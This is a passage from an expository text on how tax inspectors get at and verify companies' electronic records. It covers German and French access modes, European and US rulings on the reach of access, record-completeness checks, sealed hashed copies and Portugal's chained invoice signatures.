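In Z1, the official reads the data directly on the company's system through a read-only account. The official may use only the company's existing hardware and software, and so cannot install an analysis program and run a saved script. The query about invoice dates would be possible only if the company's own program can filter orders by both dates. Z1 is narrower than the French mode (a) as CMS describes it, in which the company should supply a query tool if its own software cannot run the query.

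In Z2, the company's staff run the query as the official instructs. The official can again ask only for analyses that the existing system can perform, so the company does not have to write a new program. If its software cannot compare the order date with the invoice date, the official has to find another way to compare them. A French company in mode (b) has no such clear limit.

In Z3, the company hands over the order and invoice data, and the official analyses them with the tax authority's software, usually IDEA. Here the script from the French example would run unchanged once the official had matched orders to invoices.

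The official can combine the modes, for example by looking through the system in Z1 to see which files exist and then asking for some of them in Z3. The choice has to be reasonable and proportionate, and a company can challenge it in the tax courts, but not merely because it prefers another mode. The company bears its own costs in all three modes. If it does not grant access in time, the authority can fine it between €2,500 and €250,000 for the delay.

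The GoBD rules out remote access in Z1, so officials have to use the company's system where the company provides access, not from their own office. The company therefore knows when an official is looking at its data and can have someone present. The rule also prevents a one-off inspection from turning into a permanent connection.

Germany has made it easier for officials to take data away. Until the end of 2022, the law described Z3 as handing over a data carrier such as a disc. Since January 2023, officials can require the company to transfer the data in a machine-readable format they specify. The same reform lets them keep and process the data on secured laptops wherever they are working, until the tax assessment can no longer be appealed. The Federal Fiscal Court had ruled in 2014 that they could do so only at the company's premises or in the tax office. In March 2024, the ministry adapted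 the GoBD and renamed Z3 from "data carrier handover" to "data handover". An official working from home may therefore analyse a copy of a company's records, but still may not access the company's system.

### How the modes compare

The table follows the query about invoice dates through all six modes. "Could alter the result" covers mistakes as well as cheating.

| Access mode | Who runs the query | Who sees the data | Who could alter the result | Who bears the cost |
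|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (a) | Official, on the company's equipment | Official, at the company | Company, by preparing an incomplete system; official, in the script | Company provides room, equipment and support staff |
| Germany Z1 | Official, with the company's own software | Official, read-only, at the company | Company, by preparing an incomplete system; official, in the choice of filters | Company provides access and support staff |
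| France (b) | Company | Official sees the results, and copies of the data on demand | Company, in the data, the script or the results | Company, including writing the query |
| Germany Z2 | Company, with its existing software | Official sees the results | Company, in the data, the query or the results | Company, but no new software |
| France (c) | Official, on the authority's machine | Official, who has a full copy | Company, before handover; official, afterwards | Company prepares copies; authority does the analysis |
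| Germany Z3 | Official, on the authority's machine | Official, who has a full copy | Company, before handover; official, afterwards | Company prepares data; authority does the analysis |

The company could alter the result in every mode, because it controls the records before the inspection starts. If it had deleted an order from its system in January, the order would be missing from the screen in mode (a), from the company's own results in mode (b) and from the copies in mode (c). The access mode only affects what can go wrong once the inspection starts. When officials run the query themselves, the company can't remove entries from the result file, but if they run it at the company, its staff can watch what they look at.

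The company and the official each have a case for choosing the mode. The company knows its own systems and has the most to lose from a leak or a breakdown, so it is well placed to judge which mode would do the least harm. But a dishonest company may choose the mode in which it can best hide something, and an official who suspects fraud would prefer to pick one the company has not prepared for. Letting the official choose solves this problem, but it gives the official good reason to ask for a full copy each time, since a copy allows any test and can be analysed without an appointment, while most of the risk of a leak falls on the company.

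French law limits the damage from a dishonest choice in two ways. First, the company must choose some way for officials to get their answer, because not choosing counts as obstruction. Second, if the company runs the query itself, officials can still demand the data and repeat the query. Only mode (a), with an official sitting at the company's computer, therefore lets a French company be confident of avoiding handing over a full copy of its order files.

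## Deciding how far access reaches

An access mode determines who runs a query and where, but someone also has to decide which files the query may read. A company's server can hold its ledger alongside employees' private emails, other companies' accounts and a supplier's software. Inspectors want to search widely because they do not know where the useful records are, while companies want to show only what the inspection needs. European courts have decided how far inspectors' access reaches in several disputes over emails, servers and bulk data, and the United States Congress wrote a separate rule for software.

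### Emails that the company sorts first

*(E-)Mails als vorzulegende Handels- und Geschäftsbriefe* (2025), decision XI R 15/23 of Germany's Federal Fiscal Court (Bundesfinanzhof), concerned a company's agreement with another company in its group. Tax officials often examine such agreements because a group can move profits between countries by setting its transfer prices, the prices its members charge each other. Here the price was the company's costs plus a markup, so the officials wanted to check the costs. The company had given them only a short description of the agreement and a table of costs from its parent's report.

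The officials demanded all emails about preparing, signing and carrying out the agreement, and all emails about the transfer-price documentation. They also wanted a journal of every email that the company and its employees had sent or received, listing the sender or recipient, date, time, subject and attachments. A further column would show whether the company had already sorted the email for tax relevance.

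On 30 April 2025, the court upheld the demand for the emails but rejected the demand for the journal. German companies must keep their business letters and other records that matter for tax, and the court treated an email as a letter in another form. The officials did not have to supply search terms, name employees or shorten the period, because they could not know which emails existed. The company could pick out the relevant emails itself and leave out private and purely internal messages. Baker McKenzie's *Can tax authorities demand the disclosure of emails* (2025) translates the German term for this right as the "right of first qualification".

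The demand for the journal failed because no law allowed officials to make it. Their right to a company's data covers only records that the company has to keep, and the journal would have listed many others. A separate provision lets them ask for documents that a company has no duty to keep, but only if the documents already exist, and nobody had yet compiled the journal. The officials argued that a list would intrude less than the emails would. The court accepted that it might, but held that even a mild intrusion needs a legal basis.

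The officials also argued that without a full list of the emails they could not check how the company had sorted them. The court answered that a good reason for wanting a list does not create a power to demand one, and that officials who found the emails useless without it could withdraw their request. This is sound as law, but it leaves the officials unable to check what the company held back. Suppose the company has 10,000 emails and hands over 400. The officials see neither the other 9,600 nor a list of them. If one employee wrote to another that the true costs were half the declared ones, the company might treat the message as internal and withhold it.

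### A server shared by several companies

Norwegian tax officials faced a similar problem and demanded everything on a server, which led to the European Court of Human Rights case *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013). Several companies in Bergen shared the server, and one of them, Kver, owned it. The tax office was auditing another, Bernh Larsen Holding (B.L.H.), for 2001. B.L.H. had no administrative staff or user area of its own. A few people from a service company managed its affairs and saved its documents under their own user names. The server also held private emails.

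At a meeting in March 2004, the officials demanded a copy of all the data on the server. B.L.H. offered them the passwords and explained how to find its own documents, but refused to let them copy the rest. When Kver also refused, the officials said they would audit Kver too and ordered it to hand over all its electronic data. As a compromise, the companies handed over a recent backup tape, which the tax office kept sealed until the authorities had ruled on the companies' complaint. The tape contained 112,316 files, and the government did not dispute that only a small part mattered for B.L.H.'s audit.

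Norway's central tax directorate withdrew the audit of Kver because the power in question did not allow officials to audit one company to learn about another. It upheld the demand against B.L.H., and the Supreme Court agreed in 2007 by four votes to one. The court held that if companies share a server but keep clearly separate areas, officials may look only at the audited company's area. If the records are mixed, officials may look through all of them, since they would otherwise depend on the company to point out the relevant ones. The court added that these companies could have organised the server differently, for example by using separate user names.

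The dissenting judge accepted that officials could look through the server but not that they could copy it. The law referred only to a "review". He considered copying a form of seizure, a power that parliament had decided not to give the tax authorities.

The companies took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the convention protects homes and correspondence, and the court applies it to companies as well as people. By five votes to two, the judges found no violation. They called the measure particularly far-reaching because the tape held so much irrelevant material, but thought the safeguards were adequate:

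- B.L.H. had a year's notice of the audit.
- The companies could complain, and the tax office kept the tape sealed in the meantime.
- They could normally attend when officials broke the seal.
- Officials had to write a report, give the company a copy and return irrelevant documents.
- After the review, the tax office would destroy its copy and delete all traces from its computers.

The two dissenting judges thought the law too vague to support copying a whole server. They also objected that officials needed no warrant and did not have to give reasons.

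The seal protected the companies less than this list suggests. In a separate fraud investigation, the police obtained a court order for the tape, and tax staff helped them review it in early 2006 while the companies were still fighting the tax office in court. The mixed data also made it harder for the companies to supervise the tax office's own review. When the office planned that review in 2008, it refused to let the companies' representatives watch the screen, partly because each would have seen the other companies' files. The representatives could observe the officials from another part of the premises and later comment on the documents selected from their own company's records.

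### Inspections without stated reasons

Norwegian law defined what officials could look for, and the companies could challenge the order before anyone reviewed the tape for the audit. Italian companies had neither protection, and twelve years later Italy lost a similar case at the European Court of Human Rights, *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), brought by twelve companies and one sole trader. Officers of the tax authority or the Revenue Police, which investigates tax offences, had inspected their premises between 2018 and 2022. The officers asked for accounts, invoices and any other relevant documents, including records the businesses had no duty to keep. They copied or sealed many of these documents, and at one company they copied the data on its server.

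The local head of the tax authority or the Revenue Police had authorised the inspections. In several authorisations, the only reason given was that the police were acting on their own initiative to gather evidence for a tax assessment. This was lawful in Italy because its highest court had ruled that officials did not have to justify entering business premises. Officials could also take documents from years not under audit.

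The Italian government pointed to guidelines for choosing which businesses to inspect, based on their type, size and risk. The European Court of Human Rights was prepared to accept that such criteria might be enough if they bound officials. The Italian guidelines were not binding, because an inspection that ignored them remained valid.

The businesses also could not get a court to review an inspection promptly. The tax courts could hear a complaint only if the inspection led to a tax bill, which might come years later or not at all. The government could not produce an example of a civil court reviewing an inspection of business premises. The Taxpayer's Guarantor, an official who hears complaints, could make recommendations but not binding decisions. The judges unanimously found a violation and awarded each applicant €3,200.

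They also found Italian law itself at fault and indicated what Italy should change. Officials should have to give reasons for an inspection and tell the business what it covers by the time it begins. The law should prevent indiscriminate access, or at least stop officials from keeping and using unrelated documents. A business that believes officials are breaking the rules should be able to get a quick, binding decision before the inspection ends.

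Within six months, Italy's parliament added an article on inspections while turning an emergency tax decree into permanent law (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Legge 30 luglio 2025, n. 108*, 2025). According to a file from the Camera dei deputati, the lower house, the article concerns the reasons given for an inquiry in the records of an inspection. The change was meant to ensure that officials justify inspections adequately, according to *Dalla CEDU allo Statuto del contribuente* (2025), published by the Italian professional magazine Ratio R-Evoluzione.

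Critics doubt that this is enough. In the sponsored article *Italy's evolving tax audit rules face ECHR compliance test after key judgment*, the tax lawyers Ludovici, Iannaccone and Gianfrate read the judgment as calling for a thorough revision of Italian law and practice. Rovagnati (2025) argues in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU* that the new article of law does not bring Italy into line with the judgment. The criticism seems fair, because the new law adds a duty to give reasons but not the quick review that the judges asked for. Written reasons help a company much more if someone can review them before officials have read the files.

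The European Court of Human Rights has since ruled against Italy again, in *Edilsud 2014 S.r.l. Semplificata and Ferreri v. Italy* (2026). Officers had searched a house that was also a company's registered office, including its bedrooms and bathrooms, as well as two cars. A public prosecutor had authorised the search but did not have to give reasons, because the house was also business premises. The inspection took place in 2018, before the new law, so the case did not test it.

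### Bulk requests for personal data

A tax authority may also ask a company for data about thousands of other people. In case C-175/20, decided in February 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered a request from the Latvian tax authority to the operator of a classified advertising website. The authority had asked for details of the cars advertised there, including the sellers' telephone numbers, and for further data every month.

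The judges held that the EU's data protection regulation applied to the tax authority. The authority could request data in bulk if it needed the data for a specific purpose, but it had to limit the data and the period covered to what that purpose required. The judges left the Latvian courts to decide whether this request went too far. Because the ruling rests on the sellers' rights over their personal data, it does little to help a company protect its own trade secrets.

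### Source code

A company owns its ledger, but the program that calculated its tax may belong to a supplier who has no part in the dispute. It also matters whether officials get the program as executable code, which a computer runs, or as source code, which programmers write and can read. A competitor who obtained the source code could learn how the product works or copy it.

Tax officials may want a company's software so they can check how it calculated a figure, or only so they can read the company's files. According to an IRS memo, if a company keeps its records in custom software, the agency must either obtain that software or do the slow, laborious work of building a new database from the records.

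US courts first had to decide whether the IRS could demand software at all. The bank Norwest prepared its tax returns with a program licensed from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, and the IRS issued a summons for the program. In 1997, a federal appeals court held that software is a record the IRS can summon. The IRS also sought source code in a dispute with the oil company Caltex that was before a federal court in Texas in 1998. That July, Congress enacted section 7612 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Special procedures for summonses for computer software* (2018).

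Section 7612 bars the IRS from summoning the source code of programs for accounting, tax returns or tax planning, unless it meets three conditions:

1. The IRS cannot otherwise reasonably check an item on the tax return, either from the taxpayer's records or by running the executable code with its data.
2. It identifies with reasonable specificity which part of the source code it needs.
3. It determines that its need for that part outweighs the risk of disclosing trade secrets.

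An official who has never seen a program will struggle to name the right part of it. The section lets the IRS proceed without doing so if the owner and the taxpayer do not cooperate. The IRS must determine that it cannot check the item without the executable code and data, and formally request them from both parties. If it does not receive them within 180 days, the law treats the first two conditions as met. An owner therefore cannot withhold the program and then object that the IRS never tried to run it. The IRS must still weigh its need against the risk to trade secrets, and any party can ask the court for a hearing on whether the IRS has met the requirements.

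The bar on summonses does not apply in four situations:

- The IRS is investigating a tax offence.
- The taxpayer or a related company acquired or developed the code mainly for its own use, not for sale.
- The IRS wants communications between the code's owner and the taxpayer.
- Another provision of the tax code already requires someone to provide the source code.

Congress seems to have been mainly concerned about companies that sell software, because it made an exception for in-house programs. The three conditions do not protect a company that writes its own tax program, however secret the program is.

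Once the IRS has obtained software in an examination, it must follow eight handling rules. They cover executable code as well as source code, except where the list says otherwise:

1. The IRS may use the software only to examine that taxpayer's return, in related appeals and court cases, and to investigate tax offences.
2. It must give the taxpayer and the software's owner, in advance, a written list of everyone who will have access.
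3. It must keep the software in a secure place. Source code stays at the owner's place of business unless the owner agrees to its removal or a court orders it.
4. It may make only the copies it needs for the analysis, and must number them and certify in writing that there are no others.
5. At the end, it must return the software and all copies, and permanently delete any copies on its machines. Everyone who had access must certify under penalty of perjury that they have returned everything and kept no copies.
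6. Nobody may decompile or disassemble the software, which would turn executable code back into something a programmer can read.
7. Outside experts must agree in writing not to disclose the software, except to people who may see tax information for tax administration, and not to help develop similar software for two years.
8. The software has the same legal confidentiality as a tax return.

The court can add orders, for example that information stay under seal. If the IRS summons source code from one company in connection with another that it names, it must notify the named company within three days of serving the summons, under the Internal Revenue Code's *Special procedures for third-party summonses*. Section 7612 was still in the Code in April 2026.

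The seventh rule bars outside experts who have read a supplier's code from competing work for two years, because they could draw on what they remember even if they kept it confidential. This makes the job less attractive to the people best able to do it, since many of them earn their living by writing such software. The limit applies only to outsiders, so it would not bind an IRS employee who leaves the agency.

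### Who decides what is relevant

Four working rules recur in these disputes: relevance to a stated purpose, initial sorting by the company, separation of mixed data, and court review. All four are hard to apply because only the company knows what its systems hold.

A stated purpose, such as checking the costs under one agreement, gives both sides a standard for judging a request, but the inspector can't tell from it where the evidence is. The German court therefore accepted a broad description of the emails, whereas Congress wanted officials to be specific about source code because a leak would do more damage. Inspectors therefore have to give the most precise descriptions when they request a company's most valuable secrets, even though they know less about those than about any other records.

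If the company does the first sorting, the inspector needs a way to check its decisions about what is relevant. A neutral expert could read a random sample of what the company left out. In the example of the 9,600 withheld emails, if 96 were relevant, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 87% of the time. If only three were relevant, the chance would be about 6%. Sampling can therefore expose careless sorting or large-scale concealment, but it would probably miss a few damaging messages. German officials would also need a new legal power to demand such a sample, because it would be mostly emails that the company is legally allowed to withhold.

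Under the Norwegian rule on mixed data, a company that has not separated its records does not get to decide how far access reaches. The rule gives companies a good reason to organise their systems before an inspection and places little burden on honest ones. But a dishonest company could save an incriminating contract in the area of a sister company that is not under audit. Inspectors can guard against this only if they know who uses each area and what kinds of files it contains, so they need to examine how the system is organised before they accept that its parts are separate.

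A judge does not know what is on the server either, but can make the company explain how it sorted its files, have an independent expert examine the disputed ones, and keep those sealed in the meantime. This process can take years. The Norwegian tax office took the tape in March 2004 and did not announce its own review until January 2008. Such a delay is acceptable for a 2001 tax bill but not for an inspection meant to stop something still going on, so the quick interim decision that the Strasbourg judges asked of Italy is very important. Companies and tax officials can turn to a court that both must obey, but states inspecting each other may have no such court.

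## Checking that the data are complete and unaltered

A correct script gives a false all-clear if the records it should find are not in the file. Suppose a company hands over its order and invoice files but leaves out the 45 December orders it invoiced in January. The official's script runs without an error and returns an empty result file, as it would for an honest company. Accidents can have the same effect, such as when an export filter skips a branch office or a copy stops halfway. Inspectors therefore check the data before relying on them. They first examine the file itself, then compare it with accounts the company has already filed, and then with records the company does not control.

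### Record counts and control totals

If a company's system shows 60,000 orders and the extract has 59,200, the inspector knows that 800 are missing and can ask for a new copy before doing any analysis. The inspector can also check amounts of money with a control total, which is the sum of a column in the extract, by comparing it with a figure from another source. Inspectors need both checks, because comparing record counts doesn't reveal that an invoice for 5,000 became 500 in the export, and comparing totals doesn't reveal the loss of a sale together with its refund. If a faulty export drops one invoice for 500 and repeats another for 500, both checks will still pass, and the inspector will notice the error only by searching for duplicates.

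The figure used to check an extract has to come from a source other than the extract. HKICPA suggests control totals kept by the department that works with the data, such as the payroll office. The totals at the top of a SAF-T file can't serve this purpose because they come from the file itself. HKICPA also warns that utility programs, which companies use for everyday sorting and copying, may not produce counts or totals automatically. An auditor who makes an extract with one of these programs has to add those checks.

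Timing causes many innocent differences. If the auditor copies the order file at noon and gets the order count from the sales department at five, the afternoon's orders will seem to be missing. HKICPA therefore tells auditors to have the company copy the data at an agreed cut-off date and time, and to reconcile the data with the accounting records before running the analysis. Some companies keep transaction details only briefly, so auditors may have to come earlier or ask the company to keep them longer. If the company's computer staff help with the work, the auditors should consider whether they improperly influenced the results.

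### Gaps in the numbering

Missing records often leave a gap in a number sequence. According to a note by the law firm Lexing, an older French tax instruction described sound computerised accounts as ones whose entries cannot change after validation and carry numbers in chronological order. An inspector can look for gaps with a short script:

```
SELECT journal_code,
       MAX(entry_number) - MIN(entry_number) + 1 AS expected,
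       COUNT(DISTINCT entry_number)              AS found
FROM   ledger
GROUP  BY journal_code
```

For each journal, the script calculates how many entry numbers there should be from the lowest to the highest, then counts how many different numbers appear. If the sales journal runs from 1 to 8,000 but contains only 7,997 different numbers, three entries are missing. The script checks each journal separately because French companies may number them separately.

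A gap in the invoice numbers may have an innocent explanation, for instance that a clerk cancelled an invoice or that the software reserved a number and then crashed. The inspector asks for the cancelled invoice or the error log and accepts the gap if the evidence supports the explanation.

The script also cannot detect entries missing from the end of the sequence. If the copy stopped at entry 7,950, the script would find no gap. The inspector needs to learn the last number another way, such as from the first invoice of the following year or an invoice that a customer received in late December.

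### One account and three missing items

The following invented account shows how much a company owed by its customers can learn, and an inspector can verify, from arithmetic alone. It belongs to a wholesaler and records the money that customers owe. New invoices are debits, which increase the balance, and customers' payments are credits, which reduce it:

1,200,000 (opening balance) + 5,400,000 (debits) − 5,100,000 (credits) = 1,500,000 (closing balance)

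The table shows what the inspector would see if the extract were complete and in three cases where 30,000 is missing.

| Case | Debits in the file | Balance the inspector calculates | Closing balance stated in the file | Balance behind the filed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete extract | 5,400,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| One debit line missing | 5,370,000 | 1,470,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
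| Whole entry missing | 5,370,000 | 1,470,000 | 1,470,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Sale never recorded | 5,400,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |

When one debit line of 30,000 is missing, the inspector calculates a closing balance of 1,470,000, but the file gives 1,500,000. The ledger is also out of balance, because the matching credit to the sales account is still there. The inspector can find this error without outside information.

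When the whole entry is missing, the debit to customers and the credit to sales are both gone, so total debits still equal total credits. If the export software numbers the entries and calculates the closing balance as it writes the file, the numbering has no gap and the arithmetic is correct. The inspector can discover the problem only by comparing the file with the filed accounts, which are based on a balance of 1,500,000 and on sales 30,000 higher than in the file.

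Filed accounts are useful for this check because the company sent them to the tax authority or a public registry before the inspection and cannot quietly change them now. However, their figures may not match individual ledger accounts. If the wholesaler has a reserve of 60,000 for customers who may not pay, its balance sheet will show 1,440,000 instead of 1,500,000, and other companies combine several ledger accounts in one published figure. The inspector therefore needs a schedule of the ledger accounts behind each figure. The opening balance of 1,200,000 should also match the previous year's closing balance.

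In the last case, the wholesaler made a sale of 30,000 but never entered it in the ledger, which should have shown debits of 5,430,000. The filed accounts also omit the sale, because the wholesaler prepared them from the same ledger. The record count, control totals, numbering and balances therefore all agree, and the inspector has to look outside the company's books to find the sale.

### Evidence from banks and customers

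An inspector could ask the bank for the wholesaler's statements. If they show 5,130,000 received during the year and the ledger records only 5,100,000 in customer payments, the wholesaler has to explain the other 30,000. It might be a loan, a deposit for a later order, or payment for the missing sale. The inspector could also check the ledger against customers' purchase records or a count of the goods in the warehouse. Each of these sources covers only part of the business. For example, the bank has no record of a sale until the customer pays.

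Under the American auditing standard PCAOB *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Asking the company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about an important figure. If two sources disagree, the auditor must do whatever work is needed to resolve the difference.

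Under the standard, a test's relevance also depends on whether the auditor designed it to find overstatement or understatement. An auditor who picks 100 sales from the ledger and asks for the delivery notes may discover that some of the sales were invented, but cannot find the wholesaler's missing sale, because it is not in the ledger. To look for missing sales, the auditor has to start with records outside the ledger, such as bank receipts or delivery notes, and check that each one has a matching entry. Tax officials need this second kind of test more often because they mainly look for understated profits.

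### Equity Funding

The best-known early failure to check computer records against the outside world involved overstatement at Equity Funding Corporation of America, a Los Angeles financial company that sold life insurance together with mutual funds. It collapsed in the spring of 1973. Its life insurance subsidiary had about 97,000 policies on its books, roughly 64,000 of them fictitious. The company sold many of the fictitious policies to reinsurers, other insurance companies that paid cash immediately in return for future premiums. Since no policyholders were paying those premiums, Equity Funding needed more and more money to pay the reinsurers.

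Auditors had approved the accounts for years. The fraud came out in March 1973, when Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the company, reported it to the New York insurance regulator and to Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst.

The invented policies were in Equity Funding's computer files alongside the real ones. An auditor who found that the files agreed with the ledger would have learned little, because the company had produced both. The reinsurers would not have been much help either, because although they were independent, they knew about the policies only from what the company had told them. Under AS 1105, a source should be knowledgeable as well as independent, and here that meant the policyholders.

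There were so many fictitious policies that a small test would have been enough. If an auditor had chosen ten policies at random and tried to contact the holders, the chance of picking only real ones would have been less than 1 in 40,000. The auditor would have had to find the addresses independently, because the company could have falsified its own list, and receive the replies directly. Some real policyholders would not have replied, so the auditor would also have had to follow up on each missing reply before concluding that a policy was fictitious.

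Newspapers treated the case as a computer fraud, and it made many accountants worry about records that existed only on tape. But in 1975 a special committee of the American Institute of CPAs concluded that customary audit procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. This conclusion was convenient for the profession because it put the blame on particular auditors rather than the standards. It also seems right, since contacting policyholders required no new technology.

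### Bank data that come through the company

Auditors often receive outside evidence in electronic form from the company they are auditing. A bank statement may come as a PDF from the finance department, or as rows in the company's accounting system that originally came from the bank. The information has an independent source, but the company could have changed it before passing it on.

PCAOB standards long had no specific rule for this, even though auditors were increasingly using such data, sometimes to test every transaction in an account. The PCAOB began studying auditors' use of technology in 2017, proposed amendments in June 2023 and adopted them in June 2024. The SEC, the US securities regulator, must approve the PCAOB's rules. Its *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) sets out the board's reasons. The SEC approved the amendments in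 August 2024 in *Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024).

The main addition on this subject is paragraph .10A of AS 1105. It applies when a company gives its auditor electronic information that the company received from someone else, such as shipping documents or customers' orders. The auditor has two tasks:

1. Understand where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, including any changes the company made.
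2. Test whether the company modified the information and evaluate the effect, or test the company's controls over receiving, keeping and processing it.

The auditor can test the information itself by comparing it with what the company originally received or with a copy obtained directly from the outside source. Some changes are harmless, and the PCAOB gives the example of converting dates from the European to the American format. But deleting records or altering a customer's details, an amount or a quantity could make the information unreliable, whether the company did it deliberately or by mistake.

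The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the PCAOB's page on them. If a company's financial year is the calendar year, the first such audit covers 2026, and the auditor would normally finish it in early 2027.

The audit industry found paragraph .10A unclear. In July 2025, CAQ's *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) asked for a delay until the regulator had explained or revised it. The regulator kept the date but softened the requirement. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), issued that September, lets auditors skip the separate testing if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. They should base this conclusion on the risk of error in the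 accounts, the importance of the information and the results of their other work.

Staff guidance from the PCAOB, *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025), followed in October. In one example, an auditor checking many small expenses receives the suppliers' invoices as PDFs. The auditor does not need to test the PDFs separately because the company stores the invoices as they arrive, the suppliers are not connected to the company, and the risk is low.

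In another example, the auditor compares all the company's settled sales with a daily feed of customer payments from the bank. The company's system converts the feed into a different format, so the auditor has to test the feed. The auditor can either compare a selection of the payments with bank statements already found to be reliable, or test the controls over the feed. In a third example, the auditor only has to compare the tax rates in a company's file with the rates on the tax authorities' websites.

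The exemption makes sense for an ordinary audit, since authenticating thousands of small invoices would be expensive and probably reveal little. But it depends on the auditor's understanding of how the company handles its data, and much of that understanding comes from the company. An inspector who suspects the company of tampering should not rely on the exemption. Under AS 1105, auditors need not be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document may not be genuine.

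International standards on audit evidence may also change. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board proposed in August 2026 to revise its standard, including the definition of evidence, to reflect digital records.

### Copying the files before the company can prepare

Companies get notice of a normal inspection, which gives them time to change their files. To prevent this, France lets tax officials arrive without warning, copy the files, and return later for the full inspection. The procedure relies on two sealed copies, which Mazetier proposed in *Amendement No 93* to a 2013 bill against tax fraud. A government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, confirms that the procedure applies to businesses that keep some or all of their accounts on a computer.

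Direction générale des finances publiques' *Copie et emport de fichiers informatiques lors d'un contrôle inopiné* (2021), the French tax administration's guidance on these visits, describes the steps:

1. The officials hand the company a notice of inspection and a charter of its rights, in person.
2. They select files that contribute to the accounts or tax returns, together with the documentation of the programs. They may also copy files from other media that the company's computer can read, such as till backups on a CD-ROM.
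3. They put the selected files on two discs or similar media, which the administration supplies, and calculate a hash.
4. They seal each copy in a secure envelope. The official and the company's representative both sign both envelopes.
5. The official writes a record of the visit in duplicate and attaches the hash. The representative may refuse to sign it, in which case the official notes the refusal.
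6. The company keeps one envelope and the officials keep the other.
7. After a reasonable interval, the officials return. They open both envelopes in front of the company's representative, calculate the hashes again and compare them with the one on the record.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the whole content of a file. If anyone changes a single digit in an invoice, the program produces a different hash, so the official can check thousands of records by comparing two hashes. If the hashes differ, the official knows that something changed but not what.

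Because the company and the officials each keep a copy, the company can show if an official later adds an incriminating record, and the officials can show if the company deletes one. Anyone who altered a file could easily calculate a new hash for it, but the new hash would not match the one on the signed paper record.

If both envelopes and both copies are intact, the inspection continues as usual. The company hands over its FEC and chooses among the three access modes. The officials may not run their analysis on the sealed copy instead of the company's files, but they can use the copy to check what the company supplies. Suppose the sealed copy contains 60,000 orders, and the file the company later provides is missing 45 of them. The officials can hold the difference against the company, which will have to explain it. If the company runs the analysis itself, the officials can run the same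 analysis on their copy and compare the results.

Officials make this comparison record by record because hashes would be of little use. A company adds new orders every day, so its current file would have a different hash even if nobody had changed the old orders. The company may also have corrected honest mistakes since the visit, and the differences will be easier to explain if it added the corrections as new entries and left the original entries in place.

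If the company cannot produce its envelope, or if someone has altered the envelope or the data, the officials may sort, total and analyse the copy they kept without offering the company its choice of three access modes. They may also use their copy if the necessary analysis is otherwise impossible. If the company fails to hand over its FEC, the officials may sort and total the accounting files in their copy, and the company also faces the usual fine. The administration must later destroy its copy.

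Under the guidance, a broken seal has a procedural consequence but does not prove that the company evaded tax. This seems proportionate, because the officials can still carry out the inspection using their own copy. But the guidance sets out no separate consequence for damage to the officials' own envelope. Comparing each copy with the signed hash would at least show which of the two had changed.

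A sealed copy preserves the files only as they were on the day of the visit. An unannounced visit gives the company less time to delete or alter files beforehand, but it cannot restore what has already been lost.

### Signing every invoice

Portugal protects records from the moment a company issues an invoice. *Portaria n.º 363/2010, de 23 de Junho* (2010), a ministerial order from the Ministério das Finanças e da Administração Pública, sets rules for certified invoicing software. The Portuguese tax authority, the Autoridade Tributária e Aduaneira, still lists the order among its certification rules. A certified program must require each user to log in and must sign every invoice. It must not have any function that changes tax information without leaving evidence attached to the original.

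A digital signature depends on two related keys. The software producer's program uses a private key to create signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them but not create them. The producer must keep the private key to itself and give the public key to the tax authority before selling the program. For each invoice, the program joins five items with semicolons and signs the resulting line. For invoice 417 from the earlier example, with a total of 1,230, the line might look like this:

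```
2026-03-02;2026-03-02T10:15:00;FT A/417;1230.00;[signature of invoice 416]
```

The items are the invoice date, the date and time when the program created the invoice, its number, its total including tax, and the signature of the previous invoice in the same series. The last item joins the invoices into a chain. Under *Oficio Circulado 50001* (2013), a circular on the technical requirements, the program leaves this item blank for the first invoice in a series.

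Suppose someone later changes the total of invoice 417 to 800. The inspector puts the new total into the line, checks the signature with the public key and finds that it no longer matches. Even if someone replaced the signature on 417, the one on 418 would fail, because it covers the original signature of 417. Removing 417 would also make the signature on 418 fail. An inspector can therefore check a long series automatically and find where a signature fails.

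Each printed invoice shows the program's certificate number and four characters from the signature. An inspector who finds a customer's copy can compare those characters with the signature in the company's database. According to ePortugal's *Consult the certified invoicing programme*, customers can look up the program in a public list. The tax authority may test a program before or after certifying it, and the government can withdraw the certificate if the program no longer meets the requirements.

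This arrangement shifts much of the trust from the company to the software producer. The inspector has to trust that the producer kept the private key secret and built the program as the rules require, but no longer needs to be convinced that a shop's staff never edit invoices. A producer with thousands of customers has more to lose from a withdrawn certificate than a single shop would. Testing one program is also easier for the authority than examining every shop that uses it.

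The signature covers only the five items in the line, so the inspector still has to compare the customer's name, the goods and the tax rate with other records. It also does not show that the invoice was true when the company issued it, since a program will sign an invoice for goods that never existed. Like a number sequence, the chain also needs a fixed end point, because a series that stops too early still consists of valid signatures. Portugal's monthly collection of invoice data helps by giving the authority its own record of how far each series had reached.

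If the wholesaler had sold goods for 30,000 without issuing an invoice, there would be no signature to check. Invoices 417 and 418 would follow each other correctly, and the inspector would again have to start from the bank statement or the customer's records. An inspector of AI developers would have the same difficulty with a computing job that was never logged.

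## Testing, running and contesting the analysis

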